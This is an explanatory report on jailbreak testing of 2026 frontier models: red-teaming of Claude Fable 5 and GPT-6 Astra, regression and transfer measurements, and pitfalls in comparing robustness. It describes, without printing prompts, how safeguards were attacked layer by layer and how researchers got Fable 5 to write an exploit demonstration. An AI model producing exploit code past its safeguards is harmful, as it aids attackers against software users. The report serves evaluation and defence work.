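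Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers to search for a universal jailbreak before Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. They spent thousands of hours in total and found none. This shows that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but one may still exist, and Anthropic says full robustness is probably impossible.

Such testers often have much more access than an attacker would. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes of them, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off certain safeguards so that the testers could attack the others separately. Testers can measure how strong each layer is by attacking it alone, then attack the layers together to see whether they miss the same attacks.

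OpenAI also uses automated attackers. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the attackers found universal jailbreaks during work on GPT-5.6, and that the company then improved its safeguards to cover them. OpenAI keeps past jailbreaks as a regression test, rerunning them on each new model to check that they still fail. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

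Comparing a new model with older ones on a fixed set of jailbreaks can exaggerate progress if the jailbreaks were written to beat the older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that attacking models wrote its fixed set to beat earlier GPT models. The older models therefore faced attacks aimed at them or their relatives, while Astra faced attacks that had to transfer to it. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise its training attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training. In another test, the attacker can react to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of $n$ attempts. This is much stricter than an average, because a model that withstands 99% of independent attempts would withstand 50 in a row only about 60% of the time.

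The system card also directly measures transfer to a newer model. Gray Swan replayed 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios, at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. (The 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition was a rate per attempt, so the two figures aren't comparable.) The attacks were written before Astra's release, and new attacks aimed at Astra might do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injections.

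Old jailbreaks also appear to work less often on new Claude models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports tests by 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks from researchers. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall's count includes any jailbreak that worked, however minor.

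In June 2026, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model, and Anthropic, which couldn't check nationalities in real time, withdrew it from everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it blocks harmless programming requests more often too.

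After this episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. The Amazon technique was not very serious by this standard. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence that Fable 5.1 had a jailbreak of critical severity, the top of the scale. That does not rule out less severe ones.

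None of the four scores measures transfer between companies' models. A technique that worked on every leading model, which no single company could fix, could get the same initial score as one that worked only on Claude. Anthropic can raise the final level at its discretion, but a separate score for transfer would be more reliable. A technique that transferred this widely would be unlike most known ones, since none of the 500 jailbreaks in the tests for FAR.AI described earlier was universal on every model.

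Public claims about jailbreaks are often too vague to assess. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards with a prompt shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Settling a claim like this requires knowing which requests the attacker made, how many times they tried, whether the model would have answered the same requests without the jailbreak, and which model replied. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it routed requests that the new classifier blocks to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an answer that seems to come from a jailbroken Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8.
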